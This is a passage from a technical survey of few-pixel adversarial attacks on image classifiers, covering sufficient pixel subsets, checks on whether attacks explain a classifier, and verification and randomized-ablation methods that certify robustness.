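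An unrestricted search tends to exploit the network's quirks, so Fong and Vedaldi had to suppress the solutions that sparse attacks look for. This is evidence against reading unrestricted attacks as explanations. However, their restrictions build in the assumption that the relevant region is smooth and connected, and a network may rely on scattered pixels.

For 5,000 ImageNet pictures, they learned masks with blur, simplified them, and then applied them with blur, noise and constant colours. The scores dropped quickly with all three, so the masks had identified regions that mattered regardless of the replacement. Neither 2025 study reports such a test. They also used 3,558 animal pictures to test whether eyes generally matter more than feet, and the masks marked eyes as more important in all 76 classes.

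### Subsets that are enough on their own

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied a weaker form of sufficiency in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a threshold when an average colour replaces all the other pixels. The method for finding one, from *What made you do this?* (2018), repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack undoes the least useful changes.

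The weaker form can select entirely different pixels. In the four-pixel picture, if pixel 1 is kept and the other three are masked in black, the classifier gives the same answer with 76% confidence. Pixel 2 is in every set that guarantees the answer, but it isn't in any minimal set under this masking rule.

On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of a picture's pixels was enough, on average, for 99% confidence. A ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly from 5% of their pixels, while four people got 19.2% right on a smaller sample of such pictures. On ImageNet, these subsets of pixels often lay along the picture's borders. For a picture of a pizza, they were concentrated on the plate and the table. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also relied on subsets that made no sense to people. A set of pixels can therefore look like noise and still be a faithful explanation of the classifier's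 answer.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the 5% subsets, and these did almost as well as networks trained on whole pictures. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns. But the original network processed the whole picture before the method chose the pixels, so the positions of the kept pixels may themselves reveal its answer.

These subsets are not unique either. Two search algorithms found different valid subsets for the same networks. For one network, a concentration of pixels along the bottom edge was due only to how the search broke ties. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) makes the same point about minimal sufficient subsets in general, and warns that some exist only because of how a method removes the other features.

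### Checks that could decide the matter

An attack is easier to verify than a heat map, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered picture. A successful attack also disproves any claim that the unchanged pixels guarantee the answer. On current evidence, though, a small set of pixels that changes the answer is better read as a counterfactual than as an account of what the classifier used. Three checks could strengthen or weaken the case that it shows what the classifier used.

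One test is whether different attacks change the same pixels. Researchers could run several attacks many times with the same counting unit, budget and allowed values, then record how often they change each pixel. Exact overlap is too strict a measure, because if 40 pixels can each flip the answer, two searches that choose among them at random will pick the same one only once in 40 tries on average. Comparing regions would be fairer, given the results for neighbouring pixels.

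Another test is stability across retrained networks. One ResNet-18 classified images with 94.8% accuracy from subsets containing 5% of their pixels, but a second copy trained from a different random start reached only 25.8% on the same subsets. If sensitive sets vary as much between networks, they describe one set of trained weights and reveal little about dogs or the training pictures. They could still correctly explain that one network, since two copies may use different pixels.

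In Lin and colleagues' transfer tests, pictures altered to fool VGG-19 also fooled VGG-16 99.1% of the time and ResNet-152 55.1% of the time. These results do not show whether attacks on different networks would choose the same pixels, because a change can fool a network even at pixels that an attack on it would not have chosen. Finding out would require attacking each network separately and comparing the pixel positions.

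The most direct check is to replace the pixels that an attack selects with a blur, a constant colour and the colours of neighbouring pixels in turn. If the classifier's confidence falls no further than when the same number of random pixels are replaced, the original values of the selected pixels mattered little, and the attack worked by adding something new.

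## Proving that no smaller set of pixels exists

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum number of pixels. A lower bound of k requires a proof that no set of fewer than k pixels can change the classifier's answer, whatever values those pixels take. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact minimum.

A picture of 1,024 pixels has 178 million sets of three pixels. An MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, has about 15.6 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five. Trying black and white at every pixel of every set would still not prove anything, because a shade in between can change the answer when both extremes fail. Take a picture with one grey pixel and a margin of

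$$m(x) = 0.3 - \mathrm{relu}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.5)$$

The margin is 0.3 when the pixel is black and 0.3 when it is white, but −0.2 when it is mid-grey.

### Checking every value at once

The number of possible pixel sets is a bigger obstacle than the infinite number of values the pixels can take. If the pixels in a chosen set may take any valid values and all others stay fixed, the possible pictures form a box. L∞ limits also define boxes, so programs that check a whole box at once already existed. They compute lower and upper bounds layer by layer through the network, enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, no picture in the box changes the answer.

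A negative bound is inconclusive, because the straight lines may be too loose. The question then requires a slower exact method, usually mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which gives each ReLU a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on and searches the combinations.

### One proof for many sets

*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduced Calzone, a verifier that reduces the number of boxes to check. If no change to a set of 50 pixels can alter the answer, then no change to any five of them can either, so one proof covers all 2.1 million sets of five within the 50.

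The three-pixel example from the first section shows this. The picture was black, with a margin of $0.5 - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.2x_3$. If only pixels 1 and 3 can change, the relu stays at zero and the margin never falls below 0.3. The same holds for pixels 2 and 3. Every pixel is in one of these two pairs, so changing one pixel can't change the classifier's answer. Whitening pixels 1 and 2 does, so the minimum is two.

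For larger pictures, Calzone takes its sets from a covering design. This is a collection of sets of $k$ pixels, called blocks, such that every set of $t$ pixels lies inside at least one block. A famous small design, the Fano plane, covers all 21 pairs of seven pixels with seven blocks of three:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Suppose an attacker may change two pixels and the box check succeeds on every block except {2,4,6}. Calzone then covers that block with smaller ones, here the pairs {2,4}, {2,6} and {4,6}, and checks those, for a total of 10 checks instead of 21. If the box check also fails on a block of the smallest size, Calzone uses MILP to decide that case.

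Larger blocks cover more sets but are harder to prove safe. Covering every set of four pixels in an MNIST digit takes at least 67,800 blocks of 50 pixels, because each block contains 230,300 such sets. With blocks of 100 pixels, it takes at least 3,984, but more of them will fail the check and need splitting. Calzone samples blocks of different sizes to estimate how often the check succeeds and how long it takes, then picks the sizes with the lowest expected total time.

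Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen describe Calzone as the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. A sound verifier never certifies an image if an attack can change the classifier's answer, and a complete one always reaches a result if it has enough time. In their tests, with limits of up to five pixels, most proofs took a few minutes and the hardest took a few hours. MILP without the coverings already failed to scale at three pixels.

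CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), allows blocks of different sizes. Such a design can be made by deleting pixels from a good covering of a slightly larger picture. For example, deleting pixel 7 from the Fano plane leaves four blocks of three and three blocks of two, which still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD compares candidate designs by predicting their block sizes, without building them, and generates the blocks of the chosen design only as it needs them. This cut the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1, and some proofs for six pixels finished within 42 minutes.

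### Using the pixel limit inside each check

A box check on a block of 50 pixels lets all 50 change, although the attacker may change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, removed this slack by applying the first section's ranking for linear classifiers to the straight-line bounds on each unit of the network. The most that changing $t$ pixels can worsen a bound is then the sum of the $t$ largest contributions, where a pixel's contribution is its weight times how far its value can move.

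Suppose the four-pixel picture had a score of 3 instead of 1.5. Its pixels can lower the score by 1.6, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.25. Two pixels can lower it by at most 2.8, which is less than 3, so no pair can change the answer. A box check cannot prove this, because it lets all four pixels change and so allows a fall of 3.55.

Replacing the pixel limit with an L1-type limit fails too. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the smallest convex region containing all changes to at most $t$ pixels is the overlap of the box with a stretched L1 region. In large pictures, the L1 region alone has almost the same volume as this overlap, but it has corners far outside the valid range, where a change to a single pixel reaches the whole L1 limit. In the example, the L1 region allows a fall of 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. In tests with more than four changed pixels, it did worse than the plain box.

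The tighter bound usually cannot prove a whole picture safe on its own, even against one-pixel changes. It succeeded on 94 of 97 safe pictures for a fully connected MNIST network, but on none for the largest MNIST network, two Fashion-MNIST networks (for small grey pictures of clothing) and a CIFAR-10 network. Replacing the box check inside CoVerD with the tighter bound made the hardest proofs 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

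An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 70 pictures correctly, and Calzone proved that no one-pixel change could alter its answer on 61 of them. Since Calzone is complete, one pixel should be enough to flip the other nine, or 13%. Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 13.9% by evolutionary search on a different network with similar training, which suggests that such searches miss few one-pixel solutions.

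### Fixing some pixels and leaving the rest free

In a covering design, all the changed pixels have to fit into one block. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. With a limit of five pixels, its verifier can check whether the answer is safe when pixel 17 changes along with any four others. One successful check rules out about 15.5 billion sets of five. The bound is tighter than the one for the whole picture because one of the five contributions has to come from pixel 17, even if that contribution is small.

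If the check fails, FocusBranch fixes another pixel, so that pixels 17 and 52 change along with any three others. It skips this pair if it has already proved every set containing pixel 52 safe. FocusBranch can also require that at least two of the five changed pixels lie in a group of, say, 50, and split the group with a covering design. CoVerD is the special case in which all five must lie in the group. FocusBranch samples each kind of check on the picture and starts with the one it predicts will be fastest.

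Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons, using four GPUs and a time limit of 30 minutes per picture (an hour for the largest network). They first used σ-zero and other tools to set aside pictures with a known attack. Of the remaining cases, FocusBranch proved 99.8% safe at three pixels, 98.8% at four, 86.6% at five and 57% at six. At five pixels, it proved 641 of 740 cases safe, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bound and 100 for the original CoVerD. The time limit puts the older tools at a disadvantage, because their own tests allowed five hours.

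FocusBranch's new way of splitting the problem helped mainly on fully connected networks. Without parallel processing, it proved 292 cases on those networks, compared with 197 for the improved CoVerD. On convolutional networks it proved 140, slightly fewer than the improved CoVerD's 155. Each unit in a convolutional network depends on a small area of the picture, so if even one pixel is left free, the bound reflects the most damaging pixel in that area. FocusBranch therefore nearly always falls back on CoVerD's kind of check on these networks, and its large lead in the main tests came from running many checks at once.

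### Where proofs and attacks meet

Deng and colleagues ran attacks and proofs on the same networks, so their results show how much remains undecided between the two bounds. The table covers the first 100 test pictures with a limit of five pixels, and uses the paper's codes for the networks.

| Network | Correctly classified | Attack known | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (afc4) | 99 | 26 | 70 | 3 |
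| MNIST, fully connected (bfc1) | 99 | 31 | 47 | 21 |
| MNIST, convolutional (bcv2) | 94 | 27 | 67 | 0 |
| MNIST, convolutional (bcv3) | 99 | 23 | 72 | 4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional (bcv7) | 86 | 32 | 32 | 22 |

For every picture tested on bcv2, we know whether changing up to five pixels can change the network's answer, and the results for other limits give the exact minimum for many pictures. Ten pictures need at most three changed pixels, ten need exactly four, seven need exactly five and five need exactly six. Another 55 need at least seven. The remaining seven need at least six, but the attempt to prove that six are not enough ran out of time. For this network at least, σ-zero and the other tools found an attack on every picture that can be attacked with five or fewer pixels.

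Proofs are much harder for colour pictures. Deng and colleagues tried ten pictures on their one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of three changed pixels. The network classified nine correctly, four of those had known attacks, and FocusBranch proved four of the other five safe. Three colour pixels contain nine values, which loosens the bounds. The largest MNIST network also had loose bounds, and a proof for three pixels took 13 minutes on average. The networks that sparse attacks usually target, such as ResNet-50, are far larger than any tested.

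A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used bounding library, reported some pictures as safe although attacks within the limit existed. The method was sound, but the code assumed that every input value lies between 0 and 1, and some networks rescale their inputs. Running a strong attack alongside a verifier takes little extra compute and can catch such errors.

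### Voting over mostly hidden pictures

Randomised ablation does not require analysing the network. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) build a new classifier that makes many copies of a picture, each showing only $k$ randomly chosen pixels. A base network classifies each copy, and the new classifier returns the most common class.

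Suppose an attacker changes $\rho$ of the picture's $d$ pixels. A copy that shows none of them looks the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the visible pixels, and $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of them avoid every changed pixel. The share of copies that show at least one changed pixel is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}$$

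At worst, the attacker turns all of these votes against the winning class, so that class's share $p$ falls by at most $\Delta$. If $p - \Delta$ is above 1/2, the class keeps its majority and the answer does not change. This holds for any set of $\rho$ pixels and any new values for them, because $\Delta$ depends only on how many pixels change.

For an MNIST digit with 45 visible pixels and 8 changed ones, the chance that a copy shows none of the changed pixels is

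$$\frac{739}{784} \times \frac{738}{783} \times \cdots \times \frac{732}{777} \approx 0.62$$

so $\Delta$ is about 0.38, and the winning class needs more than 88% of the votes. For nine changed pixels it needs more than 91%. At twelve, $\Delta$ passes one half, so even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the answer. With 45 visible pixels, this method can never certify more than 11.

Counting the votes of all possible copies is infeasible, so Levine and Feizi sample 1,000 copies to identify the winning class and another 10,000 to estimate a lower bound on its share of the votes. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence, which is a weaker guarantee than an exact verifier's proof.

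Showing fewer pixels makes $\Delta$ smaller but the base network less accurate. The best compromise on MNIST was 40 or 45 pixels:

| Visible pixels | Accuracy | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

The medians include misclassified pictures, which count as worse than zero. A competing method by Lee and co-authors replaced pixels with random values instead of hiding them, and had a median of 4 on MNIST. Hiding works better because the base network can distinguish real pixels from hidden ones. Levine and Feizi encode each grey value $s$ in two channels, $s$ and $1-s$, and set both to zero for a hidden pixel, a combination that no real shade produces.

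### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to an ordinary network that sees the whole picture. *Position* (2025) calls the model that receives the guarantee in this family of methods a "smoothed classifier". In Levine and Feizi's system, even the base network differs from an ordinary one, because it has extra input channels and is trained on mostly hidden pictures. A certificate of seven pixels for a voting classifier built on a ResNet-18 therefore doesn't contradict an attack that fools a standard ResNet-18 with two. Ablation cannot show that an attack on an existing network has found the smallest set, but it can provide a replacement whose smallest sets are provably larger.

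The table compares the certificates with median attack sizes on ordinary networks from earlier sections.

| Pictures | Certified for the voting classifier | Its accuracy | Attack on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 pixels | 96.7% | 7 pixels (CornerSearch) |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 pixels | 78.3% | 2 pixels (CornerSearch) |
| ImageNet | 16 pixels | 61.0% | 5 colour values (σ-zero) |

On all three collections, the typical certificate exceeds the number of changes that fool a typical ordinary network, though the two figures come from different networks. Ablation lowers accuracy. Without it, the same ResNet-18 design classifies 93% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The vote also takes thousands of network evaluations per picture, which Deng and colleagues call the main drawback of ablation.

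The voting classifier may be considerably more robust than its certificate guarantees. When Levine and Feizi ran the Pointwise Attack on 275 MNIST pictures, it needed a median of 31 pixels to change the answer or make the classifier abstain, compared with 9 on an ordinary network. The true median probably lies between 9 and 31. Some of that gap may exist because the proof assumes that every copy showing a changed pixel votes against the correct class, and some because the attack missed smaller sets.

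### Faster and cheaper certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing, the general method of voting over randomly altered copies of a picture, has so far worked with larger models and pictures than exact verification. The paper tries to reduce the computation by replacing the certificate with a faster substitute that imitates it. The substitute keeps the average rate of false approvals below a chosen level but, unlike the certificate, doesn't guarantee the answer for each individual picture.

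*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold for smoothing with added noise, by using a locally linear version of the network to calculate the noise's effect. Its sparse-attack results are for L1, but an L1 certificate also covers changes to a small enough number of pixels. If values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour pixel moves the picture by at most 3 in L1, so a radius of 3 covers every one-pixel change. At that radius, the method certified 76.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the best earlier method in the comparison certified 29.2%. Levine and Feizi certified a median of seven pixels on CIFAR-10, which would take an L1 radius of 21 to cover.
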